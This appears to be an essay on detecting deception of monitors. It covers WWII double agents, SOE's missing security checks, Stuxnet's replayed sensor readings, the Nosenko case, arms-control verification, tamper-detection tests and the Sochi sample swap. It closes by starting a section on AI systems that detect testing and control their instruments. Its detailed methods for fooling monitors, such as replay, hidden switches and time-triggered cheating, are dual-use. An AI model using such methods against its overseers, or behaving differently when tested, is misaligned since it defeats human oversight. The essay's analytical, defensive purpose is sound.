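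The most trusted agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. Before the British took him on, he had volunteered to spy for Germany and used a guidebook in Lisbon to invent reports about Britain. By the spring of 1944 his network supposedly had 14 active agents and 11 contacts, but all of them except Garbo were invented.

The committee used this credibility to try to convince the Germans that a larger landing near Calais would follow the Normandy landings of June 6, 1944. Its agents mostly reported the camps, badges and railway timetables of an army group in southeast England, much of it fictional, and let the German staff draw the conclusion. Three days after the landings, Garbo reported that the Allies had started with 75 divisions in Britain, when the true number was about 50. He added that none of the southeastern army group had gone to Normandy, so the main attack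 must still be to come.

According to Masterman, about seven divisions that the Germans might have sent to Normandy stayed near Calais for two weeks. He did not try to separate the agents' contribution from that of fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft. *Bodyguard of Lies* notes that the German high command never unanimously believed the deception.

### How Berlin graded its spies

An Abwehr officer who recruited a spy usually also ran him, and the officer's prestige, and probably his income, depended on how good the spy seemed. The officer was therefore the spy's chief defender when Berlin doubted him. The British found that the Abwehr hardly ever recruited people they placed in its path, but greatly trusted those it believed it had discovered itself. Senior officers often received reports without the spy's history, so they could not notice contradictions.

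The Germans did look for confirmation. On June 11 Berlin told its Madrid office that all of Garbo's reports from the past week had "been confirmed without exception". Some of the confirmation came from other agents, whom MI5 also controlled, and some from radio signals that the Allies had broadcast for the Germans to intercept. Agreement among these sources was no evidence that the reports were true, because one organization had arranged it.

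Prisoners captured in Normandy were a better source, since MI5 could not tell them what to say. They belonged to divisions that the agents had correctly reported, and the Germans took this as a reason to believe in the other divisions too. Suppose the Germans had checked 15 of Garbo's 75 divisions and found that all 15 were real. If those 15 had been a random sample, this would have been very good evidence, since with 25 fictional divisions on the list, a random sample of 15 would miss them all only about once in 1,000 tries. But only real divisions could turn up in France, however many fictional ones remained in England, so the result was no evidence about the rest of the list. Looking at the camps in England would have been a fairer test, but by then the Luftwaffe could make few flights over them, and the Allies had prepared some of what it would see.

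The Germans sometimes suspected individual agents, but their threat model seems to have left out the possibility that the British controlled all of them. MI5 once ran an agent clumsily on purpose, hoping that the Germans would see through him and that the others would look more genuine by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him.

A failed prediction did little damage to the Germans' trust in an agent called Bronx. In May 1944 she telegraphed her bank in Lisbon for £50 to pay her dentist, which was code for a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. No landing came there, but the following March the Germans asked her to use an updated version of the code to warn them of the next invasion. An honest agent could have been wrong because the Allies had changed their plans or because she had believed a false rumor, and the Germans found these explanations easier to accept than years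 of betrayal.

The Germans had one check that did not depend on anything their agents said, which was whether the agents got caught, as real spies do. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the historian Anthony Cave Brown, who wrote that Garbo had three times stayed on the air long enough for British direction finders to locate him. Garbo's controller in Madrid could have asked why nobody had arrested him, but instead recommended him for the Iron Cross.

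By the time of the landings, Garbo had been using a transmitter for about 15 months. If a real spy with a transmitter had a 5% chance of arrest each month, he would have a 46% chance of lasting 15 months, and four such spies would have only a 5% chance of all lasting that long. Four spies under British control would certainly last. If the Germans had initially seen a 5% chance that the British controlled all four, the spies' survival alone should have raised it to 53%. These percentages are invented, and the Abwehr may have thought its spies unusually skillful. But the Germans treated a long career without an arrest as an achievement, when it was a reason for suspicion.

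Masterman worried that an Abwehr officer's defection could also reveal which spies the British controlled. The defector would tell the British about every spy he knew of in Britain, so the Germans would expect arrests. If the spies kept reporting as usual, the Germans could infer that the British had controlled them all along. In May 1944 the Germans seized an Abwehr officer who had been secretly helping the British and knew enough to expose several of the best agents. The Allies invaded before the Germans had worked out what he had done.

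A careful German analyst in the spring of 1944 could have treated all the agents' reports as coming from one source that the British might well control, even though he could not have proved that the agents were false. He could then have left the probability of a Calais landing roughly where other evidence had put it. If he had been sure of British control, he could have taken the agents' interest in Calais as a sign that the landing would be somewhere else. Masterman's colleagues feared this enough to consider using only Garbo's network for the deception.

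### The missing security checks

While the Abwehr was trusting British-controlled agents in Britain, it was deceiving the British in the same way in the Netherlands. The Germans called this operation against the Special Operations Executive (SOE) the Englandspiel, or England game. SOE sent agents into occupied Europe to organize sabotage and resistance.

SOE prepared for the capture of its radio operators by giving them a duress signal, which lets a captive warn his own side while appearing to obey his captors. The operator and his headquarters agree on a small feature that every genuine message will contain, such as a deliberate mistake in a certain place. If captors force him to transmit, he leaves it out or gets it wrong. The signal works only if the captors don't know the feature and can't work it out from earlier messages, and if headquarters acts when it is missing or wrong.

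The Germans captured Hubert Lauwers, an SOE radio operator, in early March 1942 and made him transmit. Accounts differ on whether he left out his security check or sent a false one, but according to The Independent, he was confident that London would notice. London told him to prepare for the arrival of another agent, whom the Germans captured when he landed on March 27. More agents followed. According to Malcher's *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*, SOE's Dutch section was pleased for about 18 months with the news from the Netherlands, where it believed it had 62 underground networks with about 420 members.

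Security checks were a noisy signal. Operators who were tired or frightened forgot them, and bad reception garbled them. When the check is itself a deliberate mistake, headquarters can also confuse it with an accidental one. Suppose that free operators leave it out of one message in five, that captured operators always leave it out, and that there is a 10% chance that the Germans have captured a particular operator. How worried London should be after several messages without a check depends on why free operators leave it out:

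| Messages in a row without a check | Capture, if all free operators forget at random | Capture, if some free operators never use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 93% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 53% |

The last column assumes that one free operator in ten never includes the check and that the others forget it one time in nine, so free operators again omit it from one message in five overall. The first missing check is some evidence that the operator never includes it, in which case the next message will lack it too. However many messages arrive without the check, the probability that the operator has been captured never rises above 53%. People explain away a noisy duress signal in this way because each new warning seems to confirm the harmless explanation they gave for the last one.

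London could have tested that explanation by checking the messages the operator had sent before his possible capture. If he had used his check regularly then, he was not one of the operators who never bothered. Even a 36% chance that he had been captured was far too high to justify parachuting another agent to him. When the check was first missing, SOE should have stopped the drops and looked for evidence from another source. A pause would have saved the next agent if the operator had been captured, and would have delayed SOE somewhat if he was free.

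SOE radioed at least one operator about the security checks missing from his messages. This was a useful reminder if he was free, but if he was a captive, the Germans learned from it that there was a check they did not know about and could then try to force it out of him.

MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, handled the same kind of signal better. TracesOfWar's *England game* describes the MI6 agent Willem van der Reyden, whom the Germans arrested in February 1942. He gave them his code, as his instructions allowed, but left out his security check when they made him transmit. MI6 broke off contact and sent no one to join him. It may also have cut off free agents who had simply forgotten their checks.

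SOE had reasons to prefer the harmless explanation. In notes to an article on the affair, van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call its error "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a favored line of thought. He points out that other sections of SOE also ignored signs that the Germans had taken over radios, and that SOE had only two other successes until March 1943. The British government as a whole could not claim ignorance of the method, since MI5 had been using it on the Germans since 1940.

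Some evidence came from the messages' error rate, which the Germans had not thought to control beyond being careful to avoid mistakes. Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, later wrote that agents in other countries made encoding mistakes that left some of their messages unreadable, but that the Dutch messages were always readable. This perfect record was suspicious. If one in ten messages from a free agent is unreadable, 50 readable ones in a row will happen only 0.5% of the time, but captors working at a desk, with time to check each message, could easily produce such a run.

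The harm continued after the deception was discovered. SOE sent new teams to the Netherlands in 1944, but by then the British distrusted the Dutch resistance so much that it could contribute little.

### A recording in place of a gauge

The German staff and SOE could at least receive odd or contradictory messages. At Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, saboteurs used a computer program called Stuxnet to make the readings look normal during an attack. The engineer Ralph Langner reconstructed how it worked from its code and from pictures of the plant. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two variants, and the earlier one is more instructive about evidence.

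Natanz used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, which broke so often that Iran built a system to keep the plant running despite the failures. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others. Cutting off several in the same group raised the gas pressure in the rest, so another valve opened to let the excess out. An industrial computer called a controller read the pressure sensors and operated the valves for up to 984 centrifuges.

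The earlier variant placed itself between the controller's normal program and the sensors and valves. Most of the time, it passed every signal on unchanged. When it attacked, it did the following:

1. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values.
2. It played the recording in a loop to the controller's normal program, which passed the values on to the operators' screens and to any alarm routines in the software.
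3. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out, and the pressure rose.
4. It kept the relief valves shut. Separate devices worked these valves, and Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attack changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal.

While the recording played, the screens would have looked the same at any pressure. Normal readings were at least as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day, so they were no evidence against an attack. More accurate sensors, extra screens or more sensitive alarm software would not have helped, because all the readings passed through the same controller.

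The designers had planned for centrifuge failures, but their protection system relied on accurate data from the controller. The Iranians apparently wrote the monitoring software themselves, which may have protected them from a dishonest supplier, but the software could display only the data the controller sent it.

A mechanical gauge on a pipe, not connected to the controller, would have shown the rising pressure. Operators could also have made small changes to a valve at random moments and watched for the pressure to respond. In the earlier variant, the controller's commands had no effect during an attack and the readings came from a recording, so the pressure on the screen would not have responded. Real pressure readings fluctuate, so a log that repeated exactly every 21 seconds would have been a clear sign of replay, though a more careful attacker could have disguised it.

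The broken centrifuges were also evidence of the attack. Langner infers from the way the program monitored their condition that the attackers wanted to wear them out gradually. Destroying hundreds at once would have led engineers to the cause, while a few extra failures would hardly stand out in a plant where centrifuges often broke. Suppose a plant normally loses about 100 centrifuges a month, give or take 10 by chance. Ten extra failures in one month would prove nothing. Over a year, the same attack would cause 120 extra failures, while chance would typically change the yearly total by only about 35. Engineers could notice the damage by counting failures over many months, as long as the normal failure rate was steady enough for comparison.

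The later variant, from 2009, attacked the speed of the rotors by suspending the controller's normal program for up to an hour. The controller's memory kept the last normal speeds, so any screen that displayed them would have looked right. This variant did not replay anything, although many accounts say it did. In one version of the attack, the rotors slowed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then sped up again. Langner thinks that staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection. Engineers could also have used diagnostic tools to discover that the normal program had stopped, and anyone examining the plant's network might have noticed the messages that Stuxnet sent to the controllers every five seconds.

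An engineer who saw normal pressure readings and too many broken rotors could reasonably have suspected bad rotors, which were a much more likely cause in that plant than sabotage. But ruling out high pressure required a measurement that did not depend on the controller. Nobody outside Iran yet knows how much damage Stuxnet did, and Langner acknowledges that the plant's recorded problems in 2009 may have had another cause.

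### The defector who could not clear himself

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made the opposite mistake with Yuriy Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. He met CIA officers in 1962 and defected in 1964. He told them that the KGB had had nothing to do with Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, while Oswald lived in the Soviet Union. Some CIA officers concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive them, and the agency confined him for more than three years.

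James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed in a vast Soviet program of deception. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in 1961, supplied analysis that fitted this belief completely, according to *The Monster Plot* (2011), an article in a CIA journal. The two men called the supposed program the "Master Plan". Unlike the Germans and SOE, Angleton included an able adversary in his threat model, but he considered this adversary so able that any report might be its work.

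In 1976 John Hart, a CIA officer, completed *The Monster Plot*, a long internal CIA study of the Nosenko case. Heuer's *Nosenko* (1987) summarizes its findings. Hart concluded that the CIA had created its own doubts about Nosenko, and that its officers had set out to prove him guilty instead of finding out whether he was. He documented errors in the transcripts of the first meetings and false assumptions about the KGB. At the time, preconceptions made it almost impossible for any source on Soviet intelligence to prove his good faith.

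A suspicion can survive any amount of evidence if people count a source's errors against him and give him no credit for what he gets right. Suppose a genuine defector gets 10% of his checkable statements wrong, because he misremembers or exaggerates, and a plant gets 30% wrong. Each error then triples the odds that a source is a plant, and each correct statement multiplies those odds by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78.

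Suppose he makes 20 statements, 2 of them wrong, and the interrogators begin with even odds that he is a plant. If they count only the errors, they will end up 90% sure he is a plant, but if they count all 20 statements, they will end up only 9% sure. If a plant would tell enough of the truth to build up credit that he was just as accurate as a genuine defector, then true statements would be no evidence for him and errors would be no evidence against him.

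The interrogators also affected the evidence. An outline of Hart's testimony to Congress, published by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, links the conditions of Nosenko's confinement to possible misinterpretation of what he said. People in long confinement become confused and contradict themselves whether or not they are lying, so his contradictions there were poor evidence of a plot.

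The best independent check on Nosenko was the value of the information he gave away. Masterman's committee had weighed every true fact it released against the benefit it expected from the deception, and it refused to release some facts whatever the benefit. The CIA could have done the same calculation from the other side by asking how much each of Nosenko's leads would have harmed the KGB if he was a plant. Suppose half of genuine defectors with his career would expose a spy who was still useful to the KGB, but only one plant in ten would. Such an exposure would divide the odds that he was a plant by five. For a fair test, the interrogators would have had to decide beforehand which disclosures would count in his favor, because someone who believes the KGB would sacrifice anything for its Master Plan can dismiss all of them afterwards.

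The suspicion harmed more than one man. In a chapter on its effects, which CIA has released separately, Hart writes that "mirror reading", a style of analysis common among officers working on the Soviet Union in the 1960s, held back the development of new sources. An agency that treats every volunteer as a plant will avoid all the plants but also lose all the genuine volunteers. If one volunteer in five is a plant, it will turn away four genuine volunteers for each plant.

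The CIA officially decided in Nosenko's favor in 1968, but Angleton's staff still thought he was a plant. Tennent Bagley, an officer who had handled the case, argued the same in a 2007 book. Whoever was right, the CIA's reasoning was flawed, because a method that would have judged Nosenko a plant whatever he said could not show that he was one.

### What the cases leave out

People tell these stories because they are dramatic, while cases like van der Reyden's, in which a captured agent left out his security check and headquarters stopped answering, usually get a few lines. Nobody seems to have counted such cases, or the free agents whom headquarters abandoned because they forgot a check. Without those counts, we cannot say how often a missing check meant capture, which SOE needed to know.

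Other deceptions may never come to light. Somebody submitted the earlier Stuxnet variant to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might have remained unknown if the later, less carefully hidden variant had not attracted attention in 2010. Masterman's report stayed secret for 27 years.

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, conclude that deceptions almost always benefit those who attempt them. They also note that the United States and Britain had only recently declassified their files on deception in the Second World War. Their conclusion may be right, but the historical record is a poor basis for estimating a success rate. Victims never report the deceptions they fail to discover, and attackers have little reason to publicize an attempt that the other side ignored.

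In one essay in the collection, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin argues that major deceptions are unique events, so statistics from earlier cases cannot predict them. He suggests that people with a gift for empathy should judge whether suspicious information fits together into a credible plot. That could easily backfire, because MI5 worked hard to give its agents coherent stories, and the Master Plan was coherent enough to convince Angleton. In another essay in the collection, Heuer, who also wrote about Nosenko, argues that preconceptions continue to shape people's judgment even after a warning of possible deception. He recommends procedures that make analysts more open to information that does not fit their preconceptions.

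Many of the accounts also come from people with a stake in the story. Masterman was describing his own success, and Marks published his memoir long after everybody knew his suspicions were correct. When the Dutch parliament investigated the Englandspiel, no British officials gave evidence at its hearings in The Hague, although its representatives questioned some in London, the foreign secretary told the House of Commons in 1953 (Hansard, *British Secret Service Mr H M G Lauwers*).

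Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Masterman's officers knew which of their messages were false and repeatedly expected one to expose an agent, but they were nearly always wrong. The German who should have spotted the contradiction might have moved to Russia, lost his files in an air raid or never read the message closely. The Englandspiel's missing security checks are easy to interpret when listed together today, but SOE's staff saw them one at a time, among messages from free operators who had forgotten theirs.

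## Monitoring on the adversary's ground: arms control and anti-doping

Neither SOE nor the Abwehr expected the enemy to be writing its agents' reports. A government that monitors an arms treaty has to expect this kind of deception, because its instruments stand on the territory of the state it suspects, and that state has the money, experts and time to tamper with them. Arms control specialists call the inspecting side the monitor and the inspected side the host.

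### A seismometer in the other country

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a seismometer buried on the host's territory can help show whether the host is obeying a ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring country fears that the host will replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day, while the host fears that the instrument will transmit military secrets along with the seismic readings. If the monitoring country accuses the host of a test, other governments need to know that the accuser did not invent the evidence.

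Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presents a solution that took nearly two decades to develop. The solution is easier to understand after seeing why simpler methods fall short.

The monitor could encrypt the readings with a key known only to itself and the instrument. The host could not forge readings, but it also could not read what was leaving its territory. The instrument could instead send the readings unencrypted, with a short code, computed from the readings and a secret key, to prove that nobody had changed them. The host could then read the data, but it would need the key to check what the code contained, and with the key it could also forge the code.

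A digital signature solves this part of the problem. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes a seismometer with a tamper-proof module that signs each block of readings. The module reduces the block to a short number called a hash, then transforms the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can reverse the transformation and compare the result with a hash of the readings they received. The host can therefore read and check every block but cannot forge one, because the public key does not reveal the secret key.

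Other governments still have reason to doubt the signed data. The monitor built the module and may have kept a copy of the secret key, so it could forge a signed record of an explosion that never happened. After a real explosion, the host could claim that the monitor had forged the record.

Simmons's final scheme chains two or more of these authentication channels, one from each party, so that a valid record needs every party's signature. The monitor and the host each rely on their own channel to prevent the other from forging data. A third government can believe the record unless it suspects all the contributors of conspiring, and it can rule that out by contributing a channel of its own. One party cannot discredit old records by publishing its secret key, because the other signatures would remain valid.

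| Method | Can the host read and check everything at once? | Who could forge a record alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted readings | No | The monitor |
| Readable data with a secret-key code | It can read the data but not check the code | The monitor |
| One digital signature | Yes | The monitor |
| A signature from each party | Yes | Nobody |

The host still has some reason to fear hidden messages, because a signature can carry one. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same data, and the choice among them can encode information for someone who knows the secret. In the late 1970s, American officials considered a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits could have identified any one silo, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos. Some later signature methods had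 room for a couple of hundred hidden bits.

Simmons assumed that the host could cheat only by manipulating the data, for example by forging, altering or resending it. A signature shows that a particular instrument produced the data, but not that the instrument was exposed to the real signal. A host could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and the seismometer would sign an accurate record of a weak tremor. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science* from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that even extensive networks inside the host country could not be guaranteed to identify every underground explosion. How much of that risk to accept is a political and military judgment.

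The host could also feed a false signal into the cable between a sensor and the electronics that sign its output. Idaho National Laboratory calls detecting such tampering a long-standing challenge for the IAEA's unattended instruments, and has studied whether electrical noise on the cable could reveal it.

### Who has the equipment last

Inspecting a warhead is harder than listening for an explosion, because the measurement itself can reveal secrets. Both the monitor and the host need to trust the equipment. Authentication is the process of assuring the monitor that the equipment's readings are true. Certification assures the host that the equipment is safe to use near a weapon and will not reveal the weapon's design.

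The two processes conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment in private. Whichever side has it last could tamper with it, the host by adding something that makes a fake warhead pass, or the monitor by adding something that records the design. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz recommends treating equipment as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it, even if that side bought it in a shop.

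Protecting the design also removes evidence that the monitor could use to detect tampering. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, describe equipment with an information barrier, which analyzes the radiation from a weapon internally and shows the inspectors only a green or a red light. Their main worry is a "hidden switch", a secret feature that lets the host turn the light green. Ordinary tests with known radioactive sources can find broken equipment, but they cannot reveal a switch that the host leaves off during the tests, a weakness they share with the vault alarm's 59 successful tests.

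Kouzes and Fuller think random selection may be the most powerful remedy. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a version in which both sides design the equipment together and the host certifies several identical copies. The monitor then randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other to take home and dismantle. By then the host has examined every copy in private, but the monitor never has private access to the one that measures the weapon.

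Suppose there are ten copies and the monitor's examination always finds a hidden switch. The host succeeds if the monitor uses a rigged copy and takes home only sound ones. If the monitor takes home one copy, the host has the best chance by rigging five:

5/10 × 5/9 = 28%

The host's chance of exposure is then 50%. If the monitor takes home four copies, the host does best by rigging two, which gives it an 11% chance of success and a 67% chance of exposure. A state with a lot to lose from exposure would probably not try.

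The calculation assumes that nobody can alter or exchange a copy after the selection, so both sides have to guard every copy, including the spares. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the details of this stage can cause problems. The assumption about the examination is also optimistic. Brotz points out that comparing installed software with a trusted copy, bit by bit, can leave very little uncertainty. But checking whether a circuit does everything in its specification and nothing else usually leaves some doubt, and in many cases the tools to do it don't yet exist.

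### Seals and stolen keys

Inspectors often have to leave equipment behind, so they seal it to show whether anyone has opened it. In *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argue that neither seals nor standard encryption gives enough security for international nuclear safeguards. Encryption protects data in transit, but the key has to be stored inside the instrument. A host country that gets past the seal unnoticed can copy the key and then send false readings that pass every check.

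Johnston and colleagues propose a cipher that combines a one-time pad, which uses each piece of random key only once, with a table that replaces each digit with another. A one-time pad that only adds a random number to each digit keeps the digits secret but does not prevent forgery. If the host knows that the true reading was 7 and sees the instrument send 2, it can work out the number added and use it to encrypt a false reading. With a fresh random table for every digit, the host learns only that 7 became 2. To forge a different digit, it would have to guess which of the nine remaining symbols stands for that digit. Johnston and colleagues describe the cipher as unbreakable until somebody gets inside the instrument, and good afterwards. The cipher therefore limits the damage from a broken seal, but it does not protect against a false signal at the sensor.

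Designers can also make the enclosure destroy the key when it detects tampering. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia device that does this. The device also signs all data at the source and numbers every message, so a recipient can notice a missing or repeated one. A camera pointed at a sealed box also helps because, as Kouzes and Fuller note, an intruder then has to defeat the seal and the camera at the same time.

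### Challenge tests

An inspector can also assume that the seals have failed and test the equipment in ways the host could not predict. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapt fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program random inputs to find bugs. They assume that the host has the resources of a state, has full access to hardware and software, and can defeat most seals, locks and passwords.

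The test has four steps:

1. Before giving up the equipment, the inspector runs it at a series of random settings, keeps the settings secret and records the results.
2. The host takes the equipment for certification and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides use it to measure the weapon.
4. The inspector takes it back at once, repeats the same settings and compares the new results with the old ones.

Vavrek and colleagues tried this with a gamma-ray detector and a small source of radioactive cesium. They made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, varying two detector settings and the date and time on the computer's clock. Each measurement produced a spectrum, a count of gamma rays in each of 1,024 energy channels. If x and y are the counts in one channel on the two occasions, the channel's score is

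(x − y)² / (x + y)

and the score for the pair of spectra is the average over all channels. Radioactive decay is random, so the counts never match exactly. A channel with about 1,000 counts will typically differ by about 45 from one run to the next, which gives a score of about 1. An extra 100 counts would by itself give a score of nearly 5.

In the first simulated attack, the host removed 10% of a weapon's nuclear material and planted software that duplicated 10% of the counts between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the inspection. The software changed a standard programming library at runtime, so someone who read the measurement program would have found nothing wrong. But the inspector's random clock settings sometimes fell between 2 and 3 p.m., and the software then added counts to a source that had lost no material. The score exceeded the alarm threshold of 2 in 38 of the 100 comparisons,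 and never did so without tampering.

In the second attack, the software added or removed counts to bring the total closer to what a genuine weapon would produce. Changing the detector's settings also changed the total, so the software kept making corrections even when there was no fake weapon to hide. Vavrek and colleagues had raised the alarm threshold to 4 because the detector drifted between runs, but the tampering still set off the alarm 70 times in 100. One comparison without tampering also exceeded 4, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

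The first result looks stronger than it is, because the clock settings all fell between 1 and 4 p.m., so about a third of them landed in the hour of the attack. An inspector who did not know the hour might draw times from a whole week. The chance that 100 tests would all miss that hour is then (167/168)^100, or 55%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 500 tests, or a little over four hours. If the software were active for only one minute in a year, the inspector would need about a year and a half of continuous testing for the same confidence.

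Random settings don't help if the trigger is something the inspector never varies. Vavrek and colleagues point out that software could be set to cheat only when it detects plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, so a test with cesium would never trigger it. They suggest testing with standard samples of plutonium and uranium, though these would be harder to arrange. An information barrier also limits the method by reducing each measurement to between one and six bits, and warhead inspection equipment usually has few settings to vary. They present the test as one way to make cheating harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

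The inspector also cannot add new challenges after the host has had the equipment, because there is no trusted record to compare the new results with. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) therefore compares one detector with a "golden copy", another detector that has never left the inspector's control. The tests used three detectors from two manufacturers, and one of the detectors dated from 1985 or earlier. The simulated attack duplicated half of all counts, but only on Sundays.

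Ordinary differences between the detectors produced scores of roughly 3 to 15 without any attack, so a fixed threshold no longer worked. But when Li and colleagues plotted the scores against one of the settings, the attacked measurements stood clearly above a curve formed by the others. This is encouraging, but they identified the attack by eye, on graphs that marked the attacked measurements in a different color, and they did not measure a false alarm rate. The attack also duplicated half the counts, which is much cruder than duplicating a tenth, and it is not yet known whether the method can catch the smaller theft.

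### A machine that tests its own sensors

Drones and industrial machines cannot wait for an inspector to return. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) simulates a control system that tests its sensors while working. The system has to balance a pole on a moving cart using a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor, and an attacker may falsify the data from any of them.

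The system estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack and updates the estimate whenever an anomaly detector raises an alert. When the estimate for a sensor is inconclusive, the system predicts where the cart and pole should be with and without that sensor's readings. It then pushes the cart in the way that makes the two predictions differ most, and compares them with what happens next. If it classifies the sensor's readings as false, it stops using them and recalculates the position of the cart and pole from the other sensors' recent readings.

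A test like this is worthwhile only if the result could change what the system does. Suppose a test flags 95% of falsified sensors and 5% of sound ones. If the probability of an attack is 3%, a flag raises it to only 37%, so a system that ignores a sensor only when that probability exceeds 50% would keep using this one whatever the result. If the probability is 50%, the test cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 50% to 5%. These calculations assume that trusting a falsified sensor is as bad as ignoring a sound one. A bank loses far more from a burglary than from an unnecessary check of the vault, so it should test even when an attack is less likely.

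Andersson and Dán ran each scenario 50 times. In the longer attacks, the pole fell every time with the comparison methods and much less often with theirs. A version that tested its sensors did better than one that only interpreted alerts, especially when the attacker falsified several sensors. When an attack on the wheel sensor ended while one on the motion sensor continued, the version that ran tests was quicker to trust the wheel sensor again.

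In that scenario, the attacker controlled two of the three sensors for two seconds, which would have defeated a majority vote. But the system also had a model of how a cart and pole should move, and the attacker only added fixed amounts to the readings instead of imitating a plausible movement. Andersson and Dán also assume that the attacker cannot alter the system's commands or its software. Stuxnet, which replayed old readings at Natanz, also controlled the commands, and an attacker with that control would keep the push from reaching the cart.

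### The Sochi laboratory

Anti-doping programs also test people who have a reason to cheat, sometimes in a laboratory run by their own country. An athlete provides urine under supervision, and the sample is split between two numbered bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests A and keeps B sealed in case somebody disputes the result. The caps are meant to be impossible to remove without breaking, and the analysts see only the bottle numbers.

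Russia ran the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. The laboratory reported no positive test by a Russian athlete, and Russia finished at the top of the medal table. In May 2016, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the laboratory and then fled to the United States, told The New York Times how his staff had kept Russian athletes from testing positive. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and confirmed the main points of Rodchenkov's account in two reports that year.

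Selected athletes had supplied clean urine months before the Games, and the Russian security service, the FSB, kept it frozen in a building next door to the laboratory. During the Games, the athletes photographed their test forms so officials would know their bottle numbers. At night, staff passed those bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall. FSB officers took the bottles away and returned them opened, and staff replaced the urine with the clean supply.

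The laboratory's instruments then correctly found no steroids in the urine in the bottles. More accurate instruments or a digital signature on every reading would not have changed the result, because the staff had swapped the urine before it was measured. Bottle B was not an independent check, since it was in the same building and the staff swapped its contents too. Sending it abroad on the day of the test would have been a better precaution.

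Rodchenkov's testimony was not enough by itself, because he had admitted to years of deception and Russian officials called him a liar. But his story implied that there should be physical traces in the bottles, which were by then stored in Switzerland. McLaren's experts found that they could open and reuse the caps, but that this left scratches and marks inside. They found such marks on bottles from Sochi.

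The salt levels were harder to explain away. When athletes give a sample, an officer records its specific gravity, which measures how concentrated it is. Clean urine from months earlier would rarely match, so the staff added salt or water until it did. They expected someone to check the specific gravity but not the salt, and some samples ended up with more salt than a human body could have produced. They also made plain mistakes, and the samples of two women ice hockey players contained male DNA.

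Evidence that the state had swapped samples was a reason not to rely on the clean results, but it did not establish that any particular athlete had taken drugs. In February 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on the appeals of 39 Russian athletes whom the International Olympic Committee had punished. It found the evidence insufficient against 28 and confirmed violations by the other 11.

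### Cost and undetected failures

Signing data at a remote station is practical. A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended it for every critical station in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests. A later Sandia report, *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system*, describes tests of borehole recorders that sign their own data. According to Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, the network has 321 stations. GCN (2021) reports that the network sends its data over encrypted links, but that academic and other independent monitors may not. Any such weakness matters because these monitors are a useful check on the official network, since different people run them.

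Authenticating warhead equipment costs much more, because the monitor has to examine everything the equipment can do. Kouzes and Fuller recommend choosing an old, simple processor over a faster one with unnecessary features. Random selection uses up spare copies. Kouzes and Fuller also expect the cost and time of authentication to grow with the confidence governments demand.

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited the problem by measuring very little. It allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Inspectors sent their equipment 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it while the inspectors watched, and stored it between visits. The inspectors' own checks mostly showed that the counter responded to a radioactive source, which a counter with a hidden switch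 would also do.

Nobody knows how often such systems fail undetected, because successful cheating leaves the same clean record as compliance. Testers can measure the failure rate for a known type of attack by staging it, as Vavrek and colleagues did, but the result is little help in estimating the failure rate for attacks they have not thought of.

Staged tests can also fail to cover the step where cheating occurs. WADA sends laboratories samples with known contents to check their accuracy. If it had slipped a bottle containing steroids into the Sochi laboratory, the staff would probably have reported it correctly, because they swapped only the bottles whose numbers they had received from protected athletes.

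## AI systems that may influence their own tests

The staff in Sochi knew which bottles to swap because athletes had sent them the numbers. An AI system might work out for itself when somebody is testing it, and in some designs it also controls what the instruments show. Research on AI systems that control their instruments began with a thought experiment about a vault.

### The diamond and the camera

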